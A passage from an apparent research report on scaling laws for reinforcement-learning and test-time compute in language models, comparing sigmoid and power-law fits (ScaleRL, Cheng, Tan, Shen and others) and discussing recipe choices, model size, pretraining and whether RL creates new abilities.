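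ARC Prize nevertheless rejected the idea that o3 was applying brute force, arguing that no amount of extra compute would have brought GPT-4 to such a score. This argument is reasonable for the result with 6 attempts, though OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on part of the benchmark's public training set. It is much less convincing for the gain in score from 6 attempts to 1,024.

Ord, writing for Forethought, objected more generally that a straight line on a logarithmic axis can't show whether a model is reasoning skilfully or just getting more chances. *Large Language Monkeys* used brute force on purpose, and its curves also look nearly straight between about 20% and 80%, as o1's does. The line for the invented benchmark above is straight too, even though the model learns nothing from one attempt to the next.

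Ord would find a steeper slope more impressive, and he illustrates one with game-playing programs. A simple chess program examines every sequence of moves up to a certain depth, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with depth. Alpha-beta pruning skips moves that cannot affect the result, which halves the exponent. The computation required still grows exponentially, but each tenfold increase now adds twice as much depth. His example of a higher ceiling is a new method that levels off at 80% when the old one levels off at 40%. Either comparison requires testing both systems over the same range of costs, which OpenAI had not done publicly for o1 and o3. In his 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown proposes evaluating models with curves of this kind instead of single scores.

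McFadyen and colleagues compared spending a fixed number of tokens on one long run with spending it on ten runs a tenth as long, counting the ten as a success if any one succeeded. On FrontierMath, the single long run did better until the total reached 9 to 10 million tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs did better from about 219,000 tokens, and at the full budget they solved 60.6% of questions, compared with 41.7% for the single run. Longer reasoning therefore helps on FrontierMath in a way that repeated attempts with the same total tokens do not, while on Humanity's Last Exam much of the available gain comes from having more independent attempts, provided someone can identify the right answer.

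The curves also differ between generations of models in the ways Ord asked for. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving with larger budgets. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time from about 2 to 14 hours of human work. Older models gained less.

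Costs have also fallen faster than Ord expected. In January 2025, he estimated that o3's most expensive ARC-AGI result would take about five years to become a thousand times cheaper. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93% on the same benchmark at $1.88 per puzzle, about 2,400 times less than o3's $4,560 (own calculation). That was also less than the roughly $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people to solve them.

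## Why a straight line is the middle of an S-curve

Scores can't exceed 100%, so the straight lines in the published charts can only be the middle of an S-curve. OpenAI's first o1 chart ends too early to show a bend. The best public evidence on the shape of the whole curve comes from Khatri and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test whether the early part of an RL run predicts the rest.

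### The ScaleRL experiment

Khatri and colleagues mostly used an 8-billion-parameter model. They first trained it to imitate written chains of thought, then ran RL on Polaris-53K, a public collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems at random and trained on the rest, so more compute meant more passes through the same problems. After every 100 training steps, the model attempted each held-back problem 16 times, and its average success rate became one point on the curve. The vertical axis is therefore pass@1 on problems of the same kind as the training problems.

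Their recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing techniques that had done well in shorter runs. Khatri and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They describe the score with this equation:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R is the score after an amount C of RL compute, and R0 is the score before RL. A is the ceiling, so A − R0 is the total gain from unlimited compute. The rest of the equation gives the share of that gain reached at C, which is half when C equals Cmid.

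B sets how sharply the gain rises with compute. With B = 2, raising compute from a tenth of Cmid to ten times Cmid increases the share from 1% to 99%. With B = 0.3, the same hundredfold increase raises it only from 33% to 67% (own calculation).

The equation assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, and changing the recipe can change all three fitted numbers. To fit the equation, Khatri and colleagues tried every ceiling from 45% to 80% in steps of half a percentage point, each with 100 values of Cmid. They found the best B for each pair and kept the combination with the smallest squared error.

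### Predicting the second half of a long run

For the main test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to scores from their longest run up to 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued training to 100,000. The fit gave a ceiling of 64.5%, a B of 1.70 and a Cmid of about 10,900 GPU-hours. The later scores lay close to the extended curve. The same procedure worked on a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, when they fitted the curve to scores up to 16,000 GPU-hours and trained to 45,000.

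They also ran ScaleRL three times at a smaller scale to see how much a fitted ceiling varies by chance. It varied by at most 1.5 points either way, and they set their margin of error at 2 points. They did not repeat the 100,000-hour run, which used a larger batch, so its margin comes from the smaller runs.

The test was less demanding than a doubling of compute suggests, because a nearly flat curve is fairly easy to predict to within 2 points if the run stays stable. According to the fitted equation, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would have made 98% by 100,000. Since R0 cannot be below zero, the second half of the run should have added about 3 points at most. The Scout fit also ended at about 90% of the total gain (own calculations).

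The stability was notable because several of the other recipes broke down much earlier. A straight line through the two ends of the fitted stretch would have failed the test, because it would have risen by 18% of the total gain during the second half, while the sigmoid rose by 5% (own calculation). The experiment is strong evidence that the curve bends, but weaker evidence that anyone can forecast a run that is still climbing steeply.

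### Why a sigmoid and not a power law

Researchers who study pretraining usually fit a power law, which for a rising score would be

R = A − D/C^B

Here D is a constant, and each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the distance to the ceiling by the same factor. Khatri and colleagues preferred the sigmoid partly because accuracy has a lower limit as well as an upper one. As C approaches zero, the power law falls without limit, so it can hold only above some minimum compute. Discarding the points below that minimum is a significant loss of data in RL, where even the longest run had only about 75 evaluations.

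The power law's estimate of the ceiling also changed with the range of data used to fit it. Fitted to the long run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 100%. When the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours, the estimate dropped to 74%. The sigmoid gave 64.5% both times, and the run levelled off near 65%. The power law gave an accurate ceiling only when it was fitted to late training alone, for example between 30,000 and 60,000 GPU-hours.

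The algebra explains this exception. When C is much larger than Cmid, the term (Cmid/C)^B is small, and 1/(1 + x) is close to 1 − x for small x. The sigmoid then becomes

R ≈ A − (A − R0)(Cmid/C)^B

which is a power law. The two equations differ at lower compute, and that is where a developer who wants a forecast has data. In this run, the choice of equation moved the predicted ceiling by more than 35 points.

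Khatri and colleagues left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits. In most runs, this was about one pass through the training problems. The score rose quickly during this period, almost in proportion to compute, and less stable recipes also tended to stall or fluctuate. According to *How to scale RL* (2025), an Interconnects newsletter article about the study, a model often makes about 80% of its gain in the first few steps and then improves slowly.

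The cut-off is a rule of thumb, but it hardly mattered for the long training run. Including the early data left the forecast from 50,000 GPU-hours unchanged. A fit to the entire run gave a ceiling of 65.5% and a B of 1.56.

### From the S-curve to the straight line

Log-linear returns follow from the sigmoid in a few lines. Write g for the share of the total gain that the model has made. The equation can then be rearranged as

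g/(1 − g) = (C/Cmid)^B

The left side is the odds form of g, so a share of 80% has odds of 4. Every tenfold step in compute multiplies these odds by 10^B. Differentiating R with respect to log10(C) gives the slope per tenfold step:

slope = 2.303 × B × (A − R0) × g(1 − g)

The number 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10. The product g(1 − g) is largest at the midpoint, where g is a half and the product is a quarter. The slope there is

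steepest slope = 0.576 × B × (A − R0)

Shen and colleagues derived the same local slope for their chess experiments. They approximated the sigmoid with a straight line because most of their runs ended well before the curve levelled off.

The length of the nearly straight part also depends on B. Going from 20% to 80% of the total gain raises the odds from 1/4 to 4, a factor of 16. The base-10 logarithm of 16 is about 1.2, so this takes about 1.2/B tenfold increases in compute. At both ends of this range, the slope is still 64% of its maximum.

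A straight line joining those two ends differs from the curve by at most 1.7% of the total gain (own calculation). If RL adds 60 points in total, that is about one point, less than the 3.3 points a single problem is worth on a 30-problem AIME. A chart of AIME scores between 20% and 80% can therefore look straight whether or not there is a ceiling just above that range.

### Why OpenAI's curves climb so slowly

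B was 1.70 in the 100,000-hour run and 1.92 in ScaleRL's standard configuration. OpenAI's charts imply a far smaller value. If A is 100% and R0 is zero, Ord's readings of the two charts give a B of 0.30 for o1 alone and 0.33 for o1 and o3 together. Climbing from 20% to 80% of the gain takes 4 times as much compute when B is 2 and about 10,000 times as much when B is 0.3 (own calculations).

Some of this gap could come from the assumed limits. If R0 were 20% and A were 90%, the same readings would give B values of 0.46 and 0.64. But no choice of limits would give o1's curve a B of 1.70. A curve with that B makes 60% of its total gain over a roughly fivefold increase in compute (0.7 orders of magnitude). Since o1 gained 33 points on the chart, its score would have had to rise by at least 20 points over that range, but a straight line at o1's slope rises by only 12 (own calculations).

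The choice of benchmark does not seem to explain the gap either. Cheng and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to AIME 2024 scores from two RL runs and found B values of 1.23 and 1.56. The slopes of those runs, 13 and 22 points per tenfold step (converted from their natural-log figures), still lie on either side of o1's 16.5, because the slope depends on B multiplied by the total gain. The fitted ceilings in the two runs were only 36% and 47%, so the model made a small gain quickly, while o1 made a large gain slowly. Two runs with the same slope can therefore have very different amounts left to gain.

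A more likely explanation is that OpenAI changed conditions that ScaleRL kept fixed, which were the model, the problems and the length limit. During training, a commercial laboratory can add harder problems or, as Microsoft AI did, raise the length limit. Each change may raise the ceiling before the score reaches it. Several steep S-curves, each starting to rise as the previous one flattens, could together form one long, shallow line. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it trained o1 this way, though the second chart joins two different models.

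The fitted part of ScaleRL's longest run also covers a narrower range of compute, 1.5 orders of magnitude against four on OpenAI's second chart. The run took 7,400 training steps at an average of 13.5 GPU-hours each, so a ten-thousandth of its compute would not have been enough for one average step (own calculations). If OpenAI's axis shows RL compute at all, it must start much earlier in training or extend to a much larger run. Without OpenAI's numbers, outsiders can't tell how much each of these differences contributes.

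### When the two equations disagree

Cheng and colleagues compared the straight line and the sigmoid. They trained the same 14-billion-parameter base model twice, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on those problems plus 5,000 programming problems. The benchmarks were the AIME of 2024 and 2025, the easier mathematics set MATH500, LiveCodeBench, and a planning test called ACPBench. They fitted both equations to the scores up to step 200, measuring compute in cumulative GPU-hours. Then they continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

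Up to step 200, the sigmoid and the straight line fitted the scores almost equally well. The sigmoid explained between 86% and 99% of the variation in scores, depending on the run and benchmark, and the straight line explained between 85% and 98%. In three of the ten cases, the line fitted slightly better, even though it has one fewer free parameter.

After step 200, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line. Scores in the run that included programming began to level off, and the sigmoid fit them better on MATH500, the AIME, ACPBench and the average of all five benchmarks. On these, the straight line overestimated scores by a growing margin. Both equations were less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics, and scores on individual benchmarks were harder to predict than the average.

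The quality of the fits at step 200 would not have helped predict which run was about to bend. If anything, it would have been misleading, because the sigmoid's average advantage over the line was larger in the mathematics-only run, which went on to follow the line (own calculation from the published fits).

The fitted ceilings were erratic as well:

- On MATH500, the ceiling for the mathematics-only run was 100%, the highest value the procedure allowed. For the other run it was 90.4%.
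- On LiveCodeBench, the run with programming problems had a ceiling of 48.5% when compute was in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it was in training steps, with the same scores in both fits.
- For the mathematics-only run on LiveCodeBench, the fit placed the midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours, whereas the data ended at a few thousand.

Cheng and colleagues themselves warn that these values do not establish long-run limits.

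The results of Cheng and colleagues look less orderly than those of Khatri and colleagues, partly because the test was harder. Khatri and colleagues fitted and predicted scores on held-out problems from the training dataset. Cheng and colleagues used separate benchmarks, including some for skills the model was not trained on, so their forecasts depend on how well the training carries over as well as on how fast the model learns.

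A bend is easier to detect with more data. In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed team measured how the scores of AI agents rise with the hours they spend on a task. These hours differ from RL compute because the agents learn from feedback as they work, without retraining. The team ran five models on 134 long tasks, three times each for 12 hours, with some longer runs. The average scores followed the same sigmoid, with R0 set to zero.

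Across runs of 12, 28 and 72 hours, the typical error was 0.39 points for the sigmoid and 0.72 for a straight line. Some of that improvement is expected because the sigmoid has an extra parameter, but sigmoid fits to the first 6.5 hours also predicted the remaining 5.5 with a typical error below one point. Three other S-shaped equations fitted almost as well, with errors of about 0.40, so the data favour a bend but not this particular equation. The curves plot the best score so far, which can't fall, so they are bound to be smoother than a curve of RL checkpoints.

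### A shift between reasoning strategies

Cheng and colleagues also proposed a mechanism that would make both equations fit. For each of 240 questions, they collected 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the mathematics-trained model, then had another language model group the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 in the base model to 2.66 in the trained model. On one programming question, the base model used three methods, while the trained model used one of them, a binary search, in all 16 answers. But RL did more than narrow the choice, since about 13% of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

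Their theory reduces this to two stages. The model first picks a strategy from a fixed list and then uses it to work out an answer. Suppose the model has already learned to carry out the valid strategies, so that further training changes only how often it picks one. Call that probability u. For a single training problem, and with only a very weak penalty for moving away from the base model, u changes approximately as

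du/dC = k[u(1 − u)]²

where k is a constant and C is training time, standing in for compute. Growth is slow when u is near zero, because the model seldom tries a strategy that earns a reward. It is slow again when u is near one, because few failures remain to learn from. In between, it is fastest at one half. On other problems, the odds of choosing one of these strategies shift as well, by an amount that depends on how much the problem resembles the training problem. A benchmark score averages over all of them.

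Cheng and colleagues proved that a sigmoid and a straight line in the logarithm of compute both closely approximate the exact solution over a limited range, though neither matches it exactly. If u moves from a to b over the fitted range, each curve can be chosen so that its error stays within a bound that shrinks in proportion to (b − a)² as the range gets shorter. Halving b − a when it is already small therefore cuts the error bound to about a quarter.

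The main text gives bounds below 1% for stretches of up to 30 percentage points, but the appendix contains larger ones. When u goes from 65% to 95%, the bound is about 4.9 points for the sigmoid and 1.75 for the line.

The theorem accounts for the near-tie up to step 200, but it is weak support for the proposed mechanism. Any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a short enough stretch, and the error shrinks in the same way, so many other mechanisms would also produce log-linear returns. The proof also assumes that there is a single training problem and that training helps on every benchmark problem, but in the experiments, RL on mathematics lowered the score on a tool-use test from 30.9% to 22.7%. Because the result is local, a developer cannot use it to decide which equation to trust once training leaves the fitted range.

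### How far a good fit reaches

A calculation with o1's numbers shows how hard it is to infer a curve's ceiling while the curve is still rising. The table compares a straight line with two sigmoids. All three pass through 33% and, at a hundred times the compute, 66%. Both sigmoids start from an R0 of zero, with ceilings of 100% and 80% (own calculation).

| Relative compute | Straight line | Sigmoid, ceiling 100% | Sigmoid, ceiling 80% |
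|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 49.5% | 49.4% | 51.6% |
| 100 | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 82.5% | 79.4% | 73.9% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 88.4% | 77.5% |

Halfway along the observed range, the three curves differ by about 2 points, less than one problem on a 30-problem AIME. They differ by almost 9 points at ten times the largest observed compute, and by more than 21 at a hundred times. OpenAI's later chart shows o3 at about 88%, but o3 differed from o1 in more than RL compute, so we can't use that score to infer where o1's recipe would have levelled off.

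A good fit justifies interpolation. A developer with checkpoints at 1,000 and 10,000 GPU-hours can estimate the score at 5,000 from either equation if the recipe stayed the same in between. A good fit also justifies modest extrapolation for a stable recipe, with more confidence for problems like those in training than for other skills. The successful forecasts by Khatri and colleagues and in *EdgeBench* extended the fitted range by 1.8 to 2.8 times, and none covered a tenfold step.

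Estimating a ceiling requires a run that has visibly begun to flatten. ScaleRL's estimate of 64.5% is credible because the model made most of its gain within the part of the run used for the fit, then barely improved over another 50,000 GPU-hours. Shen and colleagues could determine the ceiling only for the smallest model in their RL experiments. Even a well-measured ceiling applies only to one combination of model, data and recipe. Interconnects says that Khatri and colleagues left open how different training data would change the curves, and that such fits are most useful for choosing between design options before a long run.

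## What changes the slope and the ceiling

The ceiling depends on batch size. It was 64.5% in ScaleRL's longest run, but Khatri and colleagues fitted a ceiling of about 61% for the same 8-billion-parameter model with smaller batches of attempts. The fitted curve also moved when they changed the length limit, the model or the mix of problems.

| Run | Ceiling A | B | Cmid in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
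| Standard (8B model, 768 attempts per batch, limit of 14,000 tokens) | 61.0% | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| 512 attempts per batch | 60.5% | 1.77 | 2,818 |
| 2,048 attempts per batch | 64.5% | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Limit of 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 1.65 | 4,242 |
| Mathematics and code, mathematics score | 59.5% | 2.05 | 2,896 |
| Mathematics and code, code score | 61.5% | 1.09 | 1,675 |

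The code score comes from a different set of held-back problems, so its ceiling isn't comparable with the others.

### The training recipe

Large batches and long attempts raise the ceiling but slow progress towards it. At 10,000 GPU-hours, the standard run had made 93% of its total gain, the run with the longer limit on attempts 44% and the run with the largest batches 46% (own calculation from the fits). A developer who compared the three at that point would have chosen the standard settings, which have the lowest ceiling. With small batches, scores on separate benchmarks also stagnated early, even while the score on held-back training problems was still rising.

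Numerical precision had the most surprising effect. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers in both the generating and training software, the fitted ceiling of their baseline recipe rose from 52% to 61%. The cause was a small difference between the two programs, of the kind that also disrupted Microsoft AI's run. This difference matters because the training loss weights each token by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities for it, and the mismatch is worst in the final layer, which produces those probabilities.

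The loss function also moved the ceiling. The baseline used DAPO, under which the model stops learning from a token once the ratio passes a limit. Raising that limit increased the ceiling up to a point and then lowered it. Two alternatives, CISPO and GSPO, reached a substantially higher ceiling than DAPO. CISPO caps the weight instead, so every token still contributes, while GSPO uses one ratio for the whole attempt. Khatri and colleagues chose CISPO because GSPO runs sometimes collapsed partway through, and on the larger model restarting from an earlier checkpoint didn't help.

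These ceilings are less certain than the one from the 100,000-hour run. Most of the first comparisons lasted 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and the fits left out the first 1,500. With one evaluation per 100 steps, each fit estimates three parameters from roughly 13 to 17 points (own calculation). The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its attempts hit the length limit. Its 52% ceiling is therefore an extrapolation, and the recipe would probably have broken down before reaching it.

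Khatri and colleagues then started from the complete ScaleRL recipe, reverted one component at a time to its baseline version, and trained each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the variants had ceilings within 2 points of one another, which is the margin of error. Removing the precision fix hardly mattered for the 8-billion-parameter model. Going back to DAPO mainly slowed learning, lowering B from 2.01 to 1.77. If the midpoint stayed the same, reaching 90% of the total gain would take about 16% more compute (own calculation).

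The precision fix's 9-point gain depended on a recipe whose loss was sensitive to the errors the fix removes. The fix adds little once another component has made training robust, though it did help again on the larger model. Adding up the gains that separate papers report for separate tricks would therefore overstate what a developer gets from combining them.

Several popular techniques mainly changed the speed of learning. They include penalties for long answers, different ways of averaging the loss and scaling the advantages, and a curriculum that drops problems once the model solves them at least 90% of the time. But Khatri and colleagues aren't consistent about these effects. In the shorter comparisons, they credit the curriculum and one way of averaging the loss with a higher ceiling. They also describe their scheduling method in one place as improving efficiency and in another as one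 of the few choices that raise the ceiling. With a 2-point margin and short runs, the data probably aren't enough to resolve such small differences.

Khatri and colleagues reproduced the recipes behind several published models, including DeepSeek's, and trained their own 8-billion-parameter model with each. Some methods that did better with little compute had lower ceilings, so an early lead was a poor guide to the final result. The DeepSeek recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, and ScaleRL outperformed all the reproduced recipes. These results are weaker evidence of how the recipes performed for the companies that designed them, because those companies used other models and data.

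### Model size

Scout, the larger model in the table, passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Its ceiling was also 10 points above that of the standard run. This comparison excludes the compute used to pretrain the larger model. The two models also differ in architecture, since Scout uses only some of its parameters for each token.

A cleaner comparison comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They ran RL on seven models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using one recipe and more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They repeated each configuration three times and tested the models on 500 held-back problems. Their measure is the failure rate L, which is 1 minus the share of problems solved, and their law is

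ln L = −k(N) ln C + E(N)

C is the RL compute, N is the number of parameters, and E sets the starting level. The exponent k measures how efficiently a model learns. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the failure rate by 10^(−k), so it removes the same share of the remaining failures. Tan and colleagues count only the 6N operations per token used for training, but adding a fixed 2N per token for generation would change E and not k.

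Larger models have a higher k, with diminishing returns:

k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

Kmax is the value k approaches as models get very large, and N0 is the model size at which k reaches half of Kmax. For the base models, one fit gave a Kmax of 0.135 and an N0 of 13.1 billion parameters. The table shows the share of failures that a tenfold step removes, calculated for this report from these values.

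| Parameters | k | Failures removed per tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% |
| 3 billion | 0.025 | 6% |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% |
| 14 billion | 0.070 | 15% |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% |
| Limit | 0.135 | 27% |

The returns are close to log-linear, but not exactly. A 72-billion-parameter model that starts at 50% would gain 11.6 points from one tenfold increase and 8.9 from the next (own calculation).

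The evidence that k levels off is thin, because the only model above 32 billion parameters was the largest available, at 72 billion. When Tan and colleagues fitted the law to the smaller models alone, they predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's curve well, but their estimate of Kmax was 0.152 instead of 0.135. With little compute, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion-parameter model because it could train for more steps with the same number of operations.

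Parameter count alone doesn't determine the slope. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on instruction-tuned Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the same equation fit the results, but with a lower Kmax. A tenfold increase in compute cuts failures by about 16% for the largest Llama model and 21% for the instruction-tuned Qwen model of nearly the same size (own calculation from those fits).

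Nor does the law say anything about ceilings. If every tenfold step removes a fixed share of failures, the score approaches 100% for every model, however small. That is the kind of power law that overestimated the ceiling of ScaleRL's longest run when Khatri and colleagues fitted it to early data. Tan and colleagues offer an alternative in an appendix:

L = L∞ + (N0/N)^α + λ(N) / (1 + (D/D0)^β)

D is the amount of training data, D0 is the amount at which a model has made half its gain, and N0 is a new constant here. The first two terms are the failures that remain after unlimited training, so the ceiling rises with model size. The last term is an S-curve like ScaleRL's, in which λ is the total share of failures that RL can remove. At the midpoint, this equation gives

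k = (β/2) / (1 + 2F/λ)

where F is the sum of the first two terms. A larger model can therefore have a higher k simply because fewer of its failures are out of RL's reach. Tan and colleagues kept this version out of their main results because the data did not determine several of its parts.

### Pretraining

Within a model family, bigger models are generally also better pretrained, since they learn to predict the same text more accurately. Shen and colleagues separated size from pretraining quality by using chess, where pretraining takes little enough compute to repeat many times. Their models first learned from records of human games, written as sequences of moves. They then imitated synthetic chains of thought made up of possible continuations of the game, and finally trained with RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

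Shen and colleagues pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters. For the RL stage, they used four sizes between 20 million and 680 million, each at several stages of pretraining, which made 36 combinations. They fitted a straight line to each RL run and looked for properties of the pretrained model that predicted it. The result was this joint law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log10 C − log10 Cref)

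R is the score on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, C is the RL compute and Cref is a fixed reference amount, 10^20 FLOP. L is now the pretraining loss, the model's error in predicting moves from games it has not seen, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. The two functions are

f(L) = α + β e^(−γL)

g(N, T) = a + b log10(T) + c log10(N)

The first gives the score at the reference compute, which rises as the pretraining loss falls. The second gives the slope in RL compute.

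Pretraining loss predicted the score after RL very well. Ranking the runs by pretraining loss gave nearly the same order as ranking them by score, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at a reference of 10^16 FLOP and 0.99 at 10^20 FLOP. Pretraining loss predicted scores after a lot of RL better than it predicted scores before RL.

The slope depended more on the amount of pretraining data than on model size. In four fits, each leaving out one model size, a tenfold increase in pretraining tokens raised the slope by 1.6 to 1.9 points per tenfold increase in RL compute. A tenfold increase in parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points (own conversion). This is compatible with the results of Tan and colleagues, who compared finished models and could not vary the pretraining data separately.

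Pretraining also affected the ceiling. Across ten runs of the 20-million-parameter model with the same RL recipe, the ceiling ranged from 12% to 47% and was higher for better-pretrained models.

The joint law was less reliable when predicting results for a larger model, which is where a developer would most want to use it. When Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others, using only model size and pretraining tokens, the typical error was 1.9 points. When they left out all the runs of the largest model, the error for that model was 4.8 points. The slope is also hard to interpret near the ceiling. On the easiest puzzles, the strongest models had low slopes because they had almost nothing left to gain. A developer who looked only at those puzzles might conclude that good pretraining makes RL less effective.

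Shen and colleagues tested the pattern on language with a 1-billion-parameter model trained mostly on mathematical text. They saved 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion pretraining tokens, trained each to imitate written solutions, and then ran RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and the slope again grew almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. These results are encouraging, but all 14 checkpoints come from one pretraining run of one small model.

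In the chess experiments, the best share of compute to spend on RL rose from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model as the total compute budget grew. RL was a poor use of compute on a weakly pretrained model, and extra RL could not make up for the weak pretraining.

A recipe that beats its rivals on an 8-billion-parameter model may have no advantage on a model that rarely produces a right answer. *CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on problems in combinatorics and probability. After imitation training, the model solved 2.5% of the problems in the paper's main test. ScaleRL's recipe raised this to 5.8%, little better than the 5.6% from GRPO, the older algorithm that DeepSeek used. Giving the model several worked solutions to each problem before RL, and more attempts at hard problems during it, brought the score to 14.2%.

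### Training problems and attempts per problem

The curve can differ by task even within one model. In ScaleRL's joint run on mathematics and code, B was 2.05 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. At those values, going from 20% to 80% of the total gain would take about 4 times as much compute in mathematics and 13 times as much in code (own calculation). Gains in one subject may also fail to carry over to others. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, RL on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests but did little for programming and science, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

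A developer may run out of good problems before running out of compute. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and varied how often a 7-billion-parameter model saw each problem. Repeating a smaller set of problems as many as 25 times did no significant harm, but with 100 repetitions the model began to overfit, learning the training problems at the expense of its performance on new ones.

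There is also a choice about how to spend the attempts. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write the total number as

C = Bp × n × M

where Bp is the number of problems in a batch, n is the number of attempts at each problem, and M is the number of updates. They spent about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, trying values of n from 8 to 2,048.

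The best number of attempts per problem (n) increased with the compute budget and then levelled off. Scores rose quickly but flattened early when n was small, and rose more slowly but for longer when n was large. On problems that the base model solved 30% to 60% of the time, 512 attempts eventually gave the best results, and 2,048 gave no further improvement. With only 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best n stopped rising at 256. Increasing n as the budget grows keeps scores rising for longer than any fixed n would.

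On problems that the base model almost never solved, the best n was smaller, which seems backwards. If p is the chance of a right answer, the probability that a group contains both right and wrong attempts, which the model needs in order to learn, is

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of getting at least one right answer is 1.6% with 16 attempts and 40% with 512 (own calculation). Hard problems should therefore need more attempts, as Chen and colleagues argue. But models got no right answers on many of the hardest problems, even with large groups of attempts. Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that when compute was limited, it was better to update more often on problems the model could solve.

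On the easier problems, a larger n mostly raised the share that the model solved in all four attempts, while on the harder ones it mostly raised the share solved at least once. Pass@1 can rise by the same amount whether the model becomes more consistent, as in the first case, or solves a wider range of problems, as in the second.

Khatri and colleagues found that the same choice had almost no effect. They tried 8, 16, 24 and 32 attempts per problem, using fewer problems per batch to keep the total number of attempts constant. The ceilings were 58.5%, 61%, 59% and 59.5%, with no trend. The two results are compatible because this range is narrow and the batches were small. Khatri and colleagues suspect that differences would appear in batches of more than 2,000.

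Some recipes also spend compute on judging the attempts. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) compared runs with equal total FLOP. When simple rules judged the attempts, training reward was highest with about 72% of the compute spent on updates. When a second model scored the reasoning, the best share was about 44%, partly because the judge used some of the budget. The runs were small and had few repetitions, and the best split was different for accuracy on separate tests.

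### New ability or reweighting

Researchers disagree about what sets the ceiling. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues argued that RL mainly makes a model favour reasoning it could already produce. As Shen and colleagues summarise the paper's evidence, base models match or beat their RL-trained versions on pass@k when k is large. On this view, RL makes occasional successes reliable but may lose some rare ones.

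Liu, Diao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, with special measures to keep the run stable, according to Khatri and colleagues. *ProRL* reports that the model found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. If this is right, shorter runs could understate what RL can do.

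Later experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that RL on mathematics lowered pass@1,024 on most mathematics tests but raised it from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved. The training data also mattered. On a set of programming contest problems, training on mathematics alone and training on both mathematics and code moved pass@1,024 in opposite directions.

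But pass@k at large k can rise without the model learning anything new. Suppose a base model already uses a working strategy once in 10,000 attempts, and RL raises that to once in 100. Pass@1,024 on that problem then goes from about 10% to almost 100% (own calculation). Cheng, Huang and colleagues proved within their simplified model of RL that reweighting existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k. Distinguishing new strategies from very rare ones would take far more attempts than these tests use.

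Chess allows a closer look because the number of legal moves is small and the right one is known. Shen and colleagues estimated the probability of every legal move before and after RL, averaging over 128 chains of thought per puzzle. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened right moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a right move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred while the right one stayed outside the top three. Sharpening every preference by the same factor explained the changes only moderately well, so "sharpening" is too simple a description. Still, these results don't show RL creating an ability from nothing, because a model already chooses a move with a probability of a few per cent occasionally.

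If RL only reweights the base model's outputs, the ceiling can't exceed the share of problems that the base model solves at least occasionally. A developer who reaches this limit would need better pretraining to go higher. Published runs may still be well below it. The base model used by Cheng, Huang and colleagues had a pass@1,024 of 90% on the 2024 AIME, far above the fitted pass@1 ceilings of 36% and 47%. But the 90% is partly luck, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems in 1,024 attempts each (own calculation).

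If RL can build new strategies, the base model sets no such limit. A ceiling fitted to the early part of a run could then be too low, because the model might later learn new methods. Long runs on hard problems would improve the model more than the early curve predicts. ScaleRL's longest run showed no such late rise, but it trained on one fixed set of mathematics problems, which may have put little pressure on the model to develop new methods.

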